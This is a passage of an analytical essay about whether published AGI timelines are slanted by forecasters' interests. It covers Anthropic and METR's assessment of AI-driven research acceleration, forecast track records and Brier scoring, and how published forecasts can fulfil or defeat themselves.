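### Outsiders and insiders

The usual reply to such critics is that people with nothing to sell give similar dates. When Kokotajlo published *AI 2027*, his median for AGI was 2028, only about a year later than Anthropic's date. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, has warned that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, according to Common Dreams, though this is a deadline for legislators, not a date for superintelligence. Metaculus users gave a date of about 2033, several years later than Anthropic's, for what is probably an easier milestone. Outsiders' forecasts therefore support the view that AGI is coming fairly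 soon more than they support Anthropic's particular date.

Outsiders are less independent than they first appear. Tallinn's money is one reason, although it isn't obvious why a funder would pay more for a forecast of 2028 than for one of 2032. A bigger problem is that outsiders rely on information from the companies. Lifland and colleagues moved their dates forward in November 2026 mostly because of METR's study of Anthropic, so their agreement with the company partly reflected the company's own data.

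The companies know things that nobody else does. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that outsiders struggle to tell how fast progress is accelerating because most research happens inside the leading laboratories. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and let it interview researchers, but removed a lot from the published report. McCandlish accepted that this "makes it harder for others to check METR's work", in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and the first is a financial interest. Amodei may be better informed than his critics, but they can't check most of what he knows.

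### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

A company that profits from speed seems to act against its interests when it asks to slow down. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Amodei urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. Anthropic had already begun the process of listing its shares, so he must have known that investors would read the essay.

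A real slowdown could be expensive for Anthropic. It has promised to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of the contracts, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that thezvi quotes. If its models stopped improving, customers might not spend enough to cover the bills. But a slowdown that bound every company could also help one that was falling behind. thezvi thinks Anthropic had a weak summer compared with OpenAI, and a pause would have protected it from a rival's next model. It is therefore unclear how much Anthropic would lose from a slowdown, and how far its request for one is evidence of sincerity.

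Amodei did not offer to slow down alone either. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that the rest must apply to the whole industry. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks asked why the companies needed the government's permission to slow down. Companies that agree to hold back their products might need it, because American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. A single company could slow down without permission, but it may lose its customers to a less careful one. Sacks's question is awkward for someone who says the danger is extreme, but it doesn't show that they are pretending.

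Amodei's essay appeared during METR's examination of Anthropic, which ran from mid-August to late October and found that the company's progress had doubled in speed. The headline of NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* contrasts this speed-up with the calls for a slowdown. The speed-up is good evidence that the essay had not yet slowed Amodei's own company, and critics can cite it to accuse Anthropic of failing to act on its warnings. But it is poor evidence that his dates are hype, because a laboratory that is speeding up, partly with AI's help, has more reason to expect powerful AI soon.

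Wang asked for even less in his post. He wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained self-improvement, and that the whole industry would probably have to depart from its "default path". Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with most of the post but pointed out that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it. In a second post, which TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes, Wang praised Meta for delaying its Muse model for months on safety grounds. Meta presumably lost something by that delay, but the warning made it look responsible without any sacrifice. Yet the warning was probably not pure marketing, because Wang was reacting to a rival's success. An Anthropic mathematician had claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, though the proof is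 still unverified.

### Who gains from a late date

People who play down the danger have interests too. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) recounts that Jensen Huang publicly rebuked Amodei for supporting export controls. Huang heads Nvidia, which sells the chips that the controls keep out of China. Sacks and Marc Andreessen, another investor who opposes regulating AI, each co-founded a venture-capital firm, and such firms own shares in the kind of start-up that new rules might burden. Andrew Ng was working for Baidu, which was developing AI, when he made his remark about overpopulation on Mars. AI Now's researchers want governments to concentrate on present harms, and an early date for superintelligence competes with those harms for attention. Anyone who dismisses Amodei's date because he has a stake would have to dismiss all of these people's doubts for the same reason.

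Many of them would also gain from giving an early date to a different audience. Nvidia sells more chips when its customers think AGI is close. A venture capitalist would like investors to believe that AI is about to transform the economy, but would like legislators to believe that there is nothing to regulate yet. Altman has told the public that AGI could arrive and "the world mostly goes on in mostly the same way", which would reassure a legislator but disappoint an investor. You therefore can't predict which date someone will give from what they own, and a critic can find a motive afterwards for any date.

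### How much a motive should count

A prediction is weaker evidence when the speaker has a motive to make it, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a reader gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. A disinterested expert would predict this nine times in ten if it were true and three times in ten if it were false, so hearing the expert's prediction should raise the reader's estimate to 56%. A company with shares to sell would also predict it nine times in ten if it were true, but eight times in ten if it were false. The company's prediction should therefore raise the estimate from 30% to only 33%.

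The company's statement that AGI will arrive by 2028 is nearly worthless as evidence, but it shouldn't lower the reader's estimate. The fact that Anthropic profits from early dates doesn't imply that AGI is far away. An announcement that AGI would not arrive by 2028 would be more informative, because the company rarely says so and doing so hurts its share price. After such an announcement, the reader's probability of AGI by 2028 should drop to 18%.

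No internal forecast contradicting the public dates seems to have come out of Anthropic or OpenAI. Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic and attacked it in front of millions of people, was well placed to say that it exaggerated its warnings for money. He instead accused it of moving too fast towards a machine that he also thought was coming.

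## How would one tell a biased date, and have the dates been biased?

Anyone can test a forecaster for bias by checking how their predictions turned out and how they revised them along the way. Either check can show that a forecaster leans early or late, but not why. Both work much better on predictions about next year than on a date for the singularity.

### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters usually grade one another with the Brier score. To calculate it, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster privately gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by some deadline but says 50% in public to alarm legislators. The public forecast will score 0.25 whatever happens. An honest 20% would score 0.64 if AGI arrived and 0.04 if it didn't, and by the forecaster's own beliefs that averages

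(0.2 × 0.64) + (0.8 × 0.04) = 0.16.

So the forecaster expects the 30-point exaggeration to worsen their score by 0.09, the square of 0.3. Understating a belief by 30 points would worsen it by the same amount.

The result of a single question can't show whether a forecaster exaggerated. If AGI did arrive by the deadline, the exaggerated forecast would score better than the honest one (0.25 against 0.64, where lower is better). But if the forecaster exaggerated by the same amount on 50 unrelated questions, the exaggerated forecasts would have less than a 1% chance of scoring better overall than honest ones.

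The penalty matters only if someone eventually scores the forecast. A forecaster who gives AGI a 50% chance by 2060 may die before anyone can do that. Forecasts that AI will kill everyone are a worse case, because people can score them only if it doesn't happen. The best score then goes to whoever said 0%, so a forecaster who cared only about their score would never warn of extinction.

### A date that keeps receding

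An honest forecaster can produce a predicted date that stays the same distance away, a pattern critics often complain about. Suppose that each year, if AGI hasn't yet arrived, it has a 10% chance of arriving. The chance that it is still missing after *n* years is 0.9ⁿ, which falls to one half after about 6.6 years. In January 2026, a forecaster who knew this would give a median of mid-2032. If AGI still hadn't arrived in January 2031, they would say mid-2037. The date would have moved five years later even though the forecaster's estimate of the annual chance was still 10%.

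The probability of arrival by a fixed deadline is better to track. In the same example, the chance of AGI within ten years starts at 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65.1%. A year later, there is a 0.1 chance that AGI has arrived, which makes the probability 100%, and a 0.9 chance that it hasn't, which leaves nine years and a probability of 61.3%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is still 65.1%. An honest forecaster should never expect their own estimate to rise or fall on average, because someone who expects to say 55% next year should already say 55% now.

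Applying this test takes more than counting revisions. The forecaster in the example lowers the estimate nine times out of ten, but the one large rise makes up for the small cuts. Five cuts in a row therefore don't show bias. To detect a drift, a critic would need many forecasters or many deadlines, including some where the event happened.

Real forecasts have at least not moved steadily in one direction. The AI Futures Project's medians moved later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. On Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system was about 2031 at the end of 2024, about 2033 by early 2026, and October 2032 by late July.

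### Eighteen months of results

Some short-run forecasts about AI can now be checked, and most of them predicted slower progress than occurred. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' predictions with what had happened by October 2026. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI could well arrive by 2030. In August 2025 he joined LEAP, a panel of experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) that the Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions.

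| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
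| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only by a little. Todd thinks someone who expected whatever company leaders promised in six months to arrive in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

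These misses count for less than their number suggests, because several share a cause. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often chose a forecast between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued, and those forecasts were wrong together. He also hadn't fully appreciated that test scores follow a curve on which going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects the next step to add two points will be much too cautious. Both are ordinary mistakes that have nothing to do with politics.

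Todd's own record is also short. Of his five formal forecasts, three came out within the ranges he gave and two predicted much slower progress than occurred. Two misses will fall on the same side half the time by chance, so their direction is weak evidence of bias. Their size is stronger evidence, since AI scored more than twice what he predicted on LiveCodeBench Pro a year before his deadline. His median forecast for the leading companies' revenue was $225 billion by the end of 2026, which may prove too optimistic.

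The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 people who had published at the main AI conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an important unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. An OpenAI model seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of less famous open problems. Todd had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem as important as a Millennium problem by December 2027. If mathematicians confirm the proof, which could take several years, his forecast would score 0.86, where 1 is the worst possible score.

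Forecasters underestimated AI's test scores and revenue, but they did much better on the economy. Most of them, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment within a year and a half, and there hasn't been one.

*AI 2027* did better in this period than its critics expected. When the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, it found that progress on the measurable ones was very roughly 65% as fast as predicted. Todd, relying on the group's later update, gives 70–90%, which he considers one of the most accurate results of any forecast. The scenario predicted faster progress overall than occurred, but far too little revenue. At 70–90% of the predicted pace, the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027 would take 37 to 47 months, which would move the final events to between spring 2028 and early 2029. This estimate should not reassure or alarm anyone much,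 because the scenario's last year depends on AI improving itself extremely fast, and progress close to the predicted pace in the early part is weak evidence that this will happen.

If forecasters had been slanting their numbers to alarm people, most of the numbers should have been too early, but most were too late. However, the sources that people quote most in arguments about policy, *AI 2027* and the company leaders, were both somewhat early. In March 2025, Anthropic gave the White House a date for powerful AI that was about two years away. If Todd's rule also worked over two years, which nobody has shown, powerful AI would arrive between early 2027 and early 2031.

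### Dates that nobody can grade yet

None of these results establishes a date for AGI, let alone the singularity. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026), the panel's median expert put AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster put it at 2047. The institute's definition requires an AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation that is hard for AI to master could delay the date by years.

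The 2050 date is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the panel gave a median chance of 80%. The panel was therefore giving AGI about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), not 50%. This is approximate because medians from different people don't multiply exactly. A reporter who wrote that experts think AGI will probably exist by 2050 would overstate the panel's confidence.

Members of the same panel expected slower progress on FrontierMath than occurred, and their AGI dates may be too late as well. But concluding this from their FrontierMath error assumes that an AI that keeps getting better at tests will soon be better than nearly every lawyer, manager and teacher at their whole jobs. People with late dates mostly deny that, and their success with the economic forecasts gives them some reason to.

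The AI Impacts surveys give a different reason to be wary of late dates. The median forecast for when machines would outperform humans at every task was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The passing of one year can't explain a 13-year shift. Either the researchers learned a great deal in 2023, which is quite possible in the year after ChatGPT came out, or many of them had never thought hard about the question. Nobody calls the 2060 date political, but either way it was poor guidance for a government that relied on it.

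### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR went into Anthropic to find out how fast AI was improving there at the time and how much of that speed was due to AI itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published on 5 November and became that month's main reason for moving predicted dates earlier.

METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures for computing power and staffing, internal surveys, and records of how much code Anthropic's researchers produced. They also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes much of the resulting report, which ran to about 100 pages before Anthropic cut it.

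The main measurement uses an index, devised by the research group Epoch AI, that combines a model's scores on many tests into a single number. Anthropic has its own version of the index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Based on the tests and the other evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that different ways of analysing the tests gave figures from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and that the estimate dropped to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

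The estimate may be too high for two reasons. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and real work is often not like that. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays METR's worry that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later year look fast by comparison. But METR might equally have underestimated the speed-up, because AI is taking over more research tasks and could accelerate progress further.

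METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and less in late 2025. On the simplest reading, Anthropic made an extra year of progress in the past year and AI contributed 0.8 of it, so without AI's help the company would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace.

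The staff's own estimates of how much AI helped them were far higher. In informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, people using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, with good reason, because people are bad at judging this. In a 2025 trial by METR, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow AI or not. Afterwards they thought that AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had added 19%. Today's tools are much better, so the slowdown no longer applies, but there is no obvious reason why programmers should have become better judges of their own speed.

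In May 2026 METR (2026) published a survey of technical workers, whose median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's employees gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

METR's team disagreed about how to read the evidence, NDTV reports. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most, but not all, of the project's staff accepted the estimate of a speed-up of about two times. thezvi says the team had not expected a substantial acceleration when they began. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. When people find the opposite of what they expected, wishful thinking is less likely to explain the result.

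### What outsiders can check

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions, disclose that there were cuts, and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Infobae notes that METR admitted the public must rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

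The cuts most weaken the comparison between released and unreleased models. Using public models alone, thezvi says, one can still argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic built Claude Mythos, and has otherwise continued at the same rate. The unreleased models make that hard to believe. They raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 Anthropic had reported with Haiku 5.5. If Anthropic releases these models, or others as strong, outsiders will be able to check whether METR was right by testing them.

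The assessment did find a private estimate that differed from the public one, something critics of the companies had been looking for. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

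This is evidence that Anthropic slanted the figure downward. A company trying to impress investors with the prospect of imminent self-improving AI would have rounded 1.97 up. Anthropic had a reason to stay below two, because its safety policy treats a dramatic acceleration of research as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The difference between the two versions is small, and honest caution could also explain it.

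METR is reasonably but not completely independent. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free use of their models. It has also been willing to criticize Anthropic. METR (2026) said that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion and that a staff survey cited in it provided little evidence about risk. Later work may be easier to check. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that since October six METR employees have had Anthropic hardware and office space and can publish without prior approval, though Anthropic may still remove customer data and some details of how its models work, among other things.

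### From faster research to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project relied on METR's findings when it moved up its dates for SAR, the superhuman AI researcher, and TED-AI, an AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. Karthik Tadepalli had written an explainer that largely agreed with METR, but within three weeks he had grown uncomfortable with his position. He explained why in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026).

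His most important objection is that METR studied how fast AI speeds up AI research, while superintelligence requires being better than people at medicine, diplomacy and everything else. The AI Futures Project's model treats the step from SAR to TED-AI as more AI research, so evidence that research is accelerating brings both dates forward. People who predict late dates usually dispute that assumption. They think an AI would need data from outside the laboratory, and nobody can collect ten years of patients' medical histories in a month. METR's assessment doesn't cover this, so someone who expected superintelligence in 2045 for this reason can accept all of it without changing the date. The forecasters would probably answer that a superhuman researcher could find ways to learn from much less data. Tadepalli finds the bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't thought about it nearly enough to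 settle the matter.

He also doubts that AI caused most of the speed-up. METR ruled out the computing power used to train models as an explanation, but not the computing power researchers use to try out ideas. In a model of Greenblatt's, doubling this experimental computing power relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helps no more than before. A company has strong reason to give more machines to researchers who have become more productive, so Tadepalli thinks the extra machines mattered about as much as AI's help. Arguably, AI still deserves some credit if its help was the reason for buying them. But the distinction matters for a forecast, because AI's help might grow by itself as the models improve, whereas extra chips have to be bought.

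Tadepalli's best calculation concerns the staff polls. He had shown earlier that METR's result would make sense if AI made Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast, which Greenblatt calls a "serial labor acceleration" of seven. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that an acceleration of four would make AI as useful to the company as having every technical employee work four times as fast, without AI and without tiring, and calls even that figure very unlikely. Tadepalli calculated that at seven, Anthropic ought to prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, to losing its best models. He suspects that few people there would agree to either.

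OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question. The median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's people, or 30% of its computing power, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an acceleration of about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%. The comparison is imperfect because these researchers work for a different company, and because GPT-5.2 is already useful and the answers leave out whatever it contributes. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be larger, though not by much. Multiplying his 1.10–1.12 by the 1.24 for extra machines gives a little under 1.4, which is near the bottom of METR's range but inside it. His explanation of the causes and METR's estimate of the speed could therefore both be right.

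His other evidence is Google DeepMind's recovery. Six months earlier, its public models were far behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and many people, including Tadepalli, had stopped counting it as a serious competitor. Its new Gemini models have largely closed the gap. If progress now depended mainly on having better internal AI, a company with worse internal AI should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli admits that DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models, which is a large exception because METR's case rests partly on such models.

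Finally, he calls people's reactions "suspiciously asymmetric". After METR's report, some people posted that they felt physically ill. Alarm isn't a sign of bias, and a large revision can be the right response to data that nobody outside Anthropic had seen. But if the same people bring their dates forward by years after METR's report and then ignore OpenAI's survey and DeepMind's recovery, their estimates will drift predictably earlier, which honest estimates shouldn't. thezvi, who was already expecting about this much acceleration, makes a related point about earlier estimates. He told readers who had to revise heavily that they must have been making a mistake before.

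### Who forecasts, and who gets heard

People who think AGI is near have more reason to spend their careers on it, as the recount of Armstrong and Sotala's data suggested. One can test whether this distorts the dates by asking people who weren't selected for an interest in AI, such as members of the public and superforecasters, who mostly earned that title on questions about elections and wars. These two groups did worst on the questions that Todd compared, so people absorbed in AI have so far made better short-run forecasts.

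That result comes from a period of unusually fast progress, when anyone who always expects fast progress would have forecast well. If progress had stalled for eighteen months instead, the superforecasters would have looked better than the AI experts. Todd's comparison therefore can't distinguish people who understood the trend from people who would have predicted fast progress regardless.

Media coverage also biases the dates people hear, even when every forecaster is honest. Suppose 100 people independently estimate the year AGI will arrive. Their average is 2040, and about two thirds of them are within five years of it. The earliest estimate will typically be 2027 or 2028, and the latest 2052 or 2053. An editor who wants an alarming story will interview the person with the earliest date, and one who wants a debate will invite the people with the earliest and latest dates. Neither audience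 will hear from the large group in the middle, and a legislator who follows the news will remember 2027.

The same thing happens after the fact. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt predicted the coming progress in mathematics, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd rightly credits Schmidt as one of the few people who got it right. But someone who makes many bold predictions will usually have a correct one to quote, and a single success doesn't show how often the others failed. To find out, somebody would have to collect and score all of Schmidt's predictions and all of Marcus's.

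## Can publishing a date change when the event happens?

Publishing a date could bring the event forward or delay it, because investors, engineers and officials read predictions about AI and may act on them. Astronomers' predictions, by contrast, don't affect when Halley's comet returns. A score shows how good a forecast was only if the forecast didn't influence the result.

### Prophecies that cause or prevent themselves

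The sociologist Robert Merton, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), told a story about a healthy bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that it is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because it can't repay everyone at once. Whoever started the rumour can then cite the collapse as proof. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that makes people behave in a way that makes it true. He also described two nations that think war is inevitable and arm against each other until they fight. In a footnote he mentioned the opposite, a "suicidal prophecy", now usually called a self-defeating forecast, which changes people's behaviour so that it fails to come true.

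Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at first and becomes true because people act on it. If AGI would have arrived in 2027 anyway, a prediction of 2027 would be correct but not self-fulfilling, even if it encouraged the engineers.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because people react to them. As Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved in 1954 that this was too pessimistic, and so did Herbert Simon, who later predicted thinking machines within twenty years. If people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast, there is some forecast that already accounts for the reaction it will cause and so stays correct after publication.

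Machine-learning researchers took up the problem much later. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it predicts, and "performatively stable" if it matches the outcomes that follow once people have acted on it.

### A worked example

Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by some deadline if nobody publishes a forecast. Publishing a probability *f* attracts investors, which raises the chance by 0.3*f*. The published forecast is correct only if

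*f* = 0.20 + 0.3*f*, so *f* = 0.20 ÷ 0.70, or about 29%.

A forecaster who publishes the original 20% will be wrong, because publication raises the chance to 26%. If they correct the forecast to 26%, the chance becomes 27.8%, and each further correction brings the chance closer to 28.6%.

Suppose instead that publication alarms governments, which lowers the chance by 0.5*f*. The correct forecast is then 0.20 ÷ 1.50, or about 13%. Publishing 20% lowers the chance to 10%, and publishing 10% makes it 15%. The corrected forecasts alternate between too high and too low until they settle near 13%.

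Perdomo and colleagues worked out when repeated corrections like these settle on a stable forecast. They do in the example because each extra percentage point in the forecast changes the chance of the event by less than a point. If it changed the chance by more than a point, each correction would move the forecast further from the right answer. The AI Futures Project makes similar corrections whenever it updates its timelines, perhaps without meaning to. If *AI 2027* persuaded anyone to build a data centre, the data for the next forecast include the effect on AI progress.

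The example leaves out a lot. Nobody has measured how much AI forecasts affect AI progress, or even whether they speed it up or slow it down. Investors and governments can also react at the same time, and with both effects the correct forecast would be 0.20 ÷ 1.20, or about 17%. Revising a forecast doesn't undo what a company has already spent on chips, and many readers react to a title or a story without ever seeing the probability.

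Reactions can also be abrupt. Suppose a government declares an emergency whenever the published forecast reaches 15%, and this cuts the chance of AGI from 20% to 5%. No single forecast can then be correct, because any forecast below 15% is too low and any other is too high. Perdomo shows that a forecaster can still be right on average by choosing between forecasts at random. If they published 14.9% two thirds of the time and 15% otherwise, the forecasts and the chance of AGI would both average about 15%. That solves the mathematical problem, but no government would want a random choice to decide whether it declared an emergency.

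A forecast can be correct and still score badly. Suppose Merton's depositors believe whatever they read, so the bank's chance of failing always equals the published probability. Forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% would all be correct, but 0% and 100% would get a perfect Brier score of 0, while 50% would get 0.25, the worst score of any forecast available. Perdomo proves that forecasts can match the outcomes they cause and still predict as badly as this. A forecaster who cared only about the score would also have no reason to prefer saving the bank to ruining it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish between learning, which means finding patterns in the world as it is, and steering, which means changing the world so that it is easier to predict, as the forecaster who announced 100% would have done.

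### Could an early date start a race?

In the worked example, fairly strong reactions moved the correct forecast from 20% to only between 13% and 29%. Forecasters disagree by more than that for other reasons, so feedback is probably not the main source of error in their dates. But if AGI is dangerous, publishing a number that raises its probability by nearly nine percentage points could do a lot of harm.

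Saffron Huang, who studies AI's effects on society at Anthropic, raised this objection soon after *AI 2027* came out. She wrote that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately was "highly counterproductive for good outcomes", and discussed her view in *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a podcast from the magazine Reboot. Huang thought the authors' forecasting credentials and smooth story made the events look inevitable. A friend of hers who works in AI safety found *AI 2027* depressing and discouraging. She compared the danger to venture capital, where hype leads investors to fund a technology and their money then helps it win the market.

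An early date could also start the kind of race between states that Fisher and Severini warn about, much like the arms build-up between Merton's two nations. One critic of *AI 2027* thought that readers had mostly taken it as a warning about competition with China. If so, some of them drew nearly the opposite of the intended lesson.

*AI 2027* had anticipated part of this objection. In a footnote quoted in *se gyges response to ai 2027*, it denied trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and said "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". That denial concerns motives and doesn't address Huang's worry about the effects.

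Kokotajlo also replied to Huang directly. By her account, he agreed that a self-fulfilling prophecy would be bad but didn't expect to have that much influence. He said the team would publish a positive vision and policy recommendations later, because they would make more sense once people understood where AI was heading by default. He also preferred a broad public conversation to asking a few powerful people to use their influence privately, because he thought there were "no adults in the room".

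Huang thought he underrated his influence and should have waited until the recommendations were ready. She was probably right about his influence, since the American vice-president read the scenario. Readers had the frightening date for 15 months before the recommendations came out in *AI 2040*, which calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, Axios reported.

It is harder to show that *AI 2027* sped up a race. The commission that recommended an American "Manhattan Project-like" programme did so five months before the scenario appeared, and investors were already spending heavily on AI. The website was not blocked in China, but many of the posts about the scenario there got few views. Some writers there took it seriously, while others called it alarmist or treated it as science fiction. The scenario may still have pushed a few officials or investors towards racing, but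 there seems to be no good evidence either way.

Keeping dates secret wouldn't solve the problem. AI companies would go on using their own forecasts, so legislators and the public would lose the most. Huang's better suggestion is that forecasters show which decisions would alter the outcome, so that readers know what they could do about it. Jessica similarly said that a forecast does some good if a frightened reader's natural reaction is to write to a member of Congress, and that helps. With an election forecast, the natural reaction can be to stay at home. Some people think that confident predictions of a Hillary Clinton victory in 2016 kept some of her supporters from voting, though Jessica noted that nobody is likely to admit to staying at home for that reason.

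### "Assuming no deliberate slowdown"

A published date can also be self-defeating. If a forecaster predicts SAR (the superhuman AI researcher) for 2027 and alarmed governments impose a pause, SAR doesn't arrive in 2027, and the forecast looks wrong because people believed it. Forecasters can avoid this by adding "assuming no deliberate slowdown", which is a reasonable condition because engineers know more about how fast AI could improve than about what Congress will do.

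But the condition also makes a missed date harder to score, because someone has to decide what counts as a slowdown. Meta deliberately delayed a model for months on safety grounds, which slowed the company but probably didn't slow the industry much. A forecaster who wants to excuse a missed date can find an event like this in almost any year. Lifland and colleagues require a "substantial" slowdown, which rules out small delays but still leaves a lot of room for dispute. The condition also means that a forecast can be scored only if it doesn't persuade governments to act.

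Even if everyone agrees on what a slowdown is, "if nobody intervenes" can mean two things. Suppose AI is equally likely to be on a fast path, which leads to SAR in 2027 unless somebody intervenes, or on a slow path, which doesn't. Governments notice some of the signs and impose a slowdown in half of the fast cases and none of the slow ones. If governments never intervened, the chance of SAR in 2027 would be 50%. But out of 100 cases, 25 are fast without a slowdown and 50 are slow, so SAR arrives in 2027 in only a third of the 75 cases without a slowdown. An honest forecaster who said "50% if nobody intervenes" would seem to have exaggerated. The forecaster needs to say whether the 50% is for a world where governments would do nothing whatever they saw, or for the cases where they actually do nothing.

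Publishing the probability of a slowdown as well would help, because people could score that number whether or not one happened. A bet without the condition is simpler. Soon after *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo and colleagues bet Diego Basch $100 at even odds that AI would reach their superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028, with a named judge. They announced no exception for a slowdown, so they could lose $100 if a pause succeeded, though they would presumably be glad to accept that loss.

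### Crying wolf

People who warn of a disaster that doesn't come may be ignored the next time. This is the "crying wolf" objection to early dates, and it applies even if the forecasters are honest. A failed prediction can also hurt people who had no part in it. When the boldest promises of early AI researchers failed, Lighthill counted the failures against the whole field.

In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), predicted that people would look back on the scenario and think it had been too fast. He thought *AI 2027* should have warned of this more visibly. Like Lifland, he noted that a story made of likely steps leaves out surprises, and he added that surprises can slow AI down more than they can speed it up. The backlash he predicted began within a year of publication, when newspapers reported that the *AI 2027* team had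 postponed the date.

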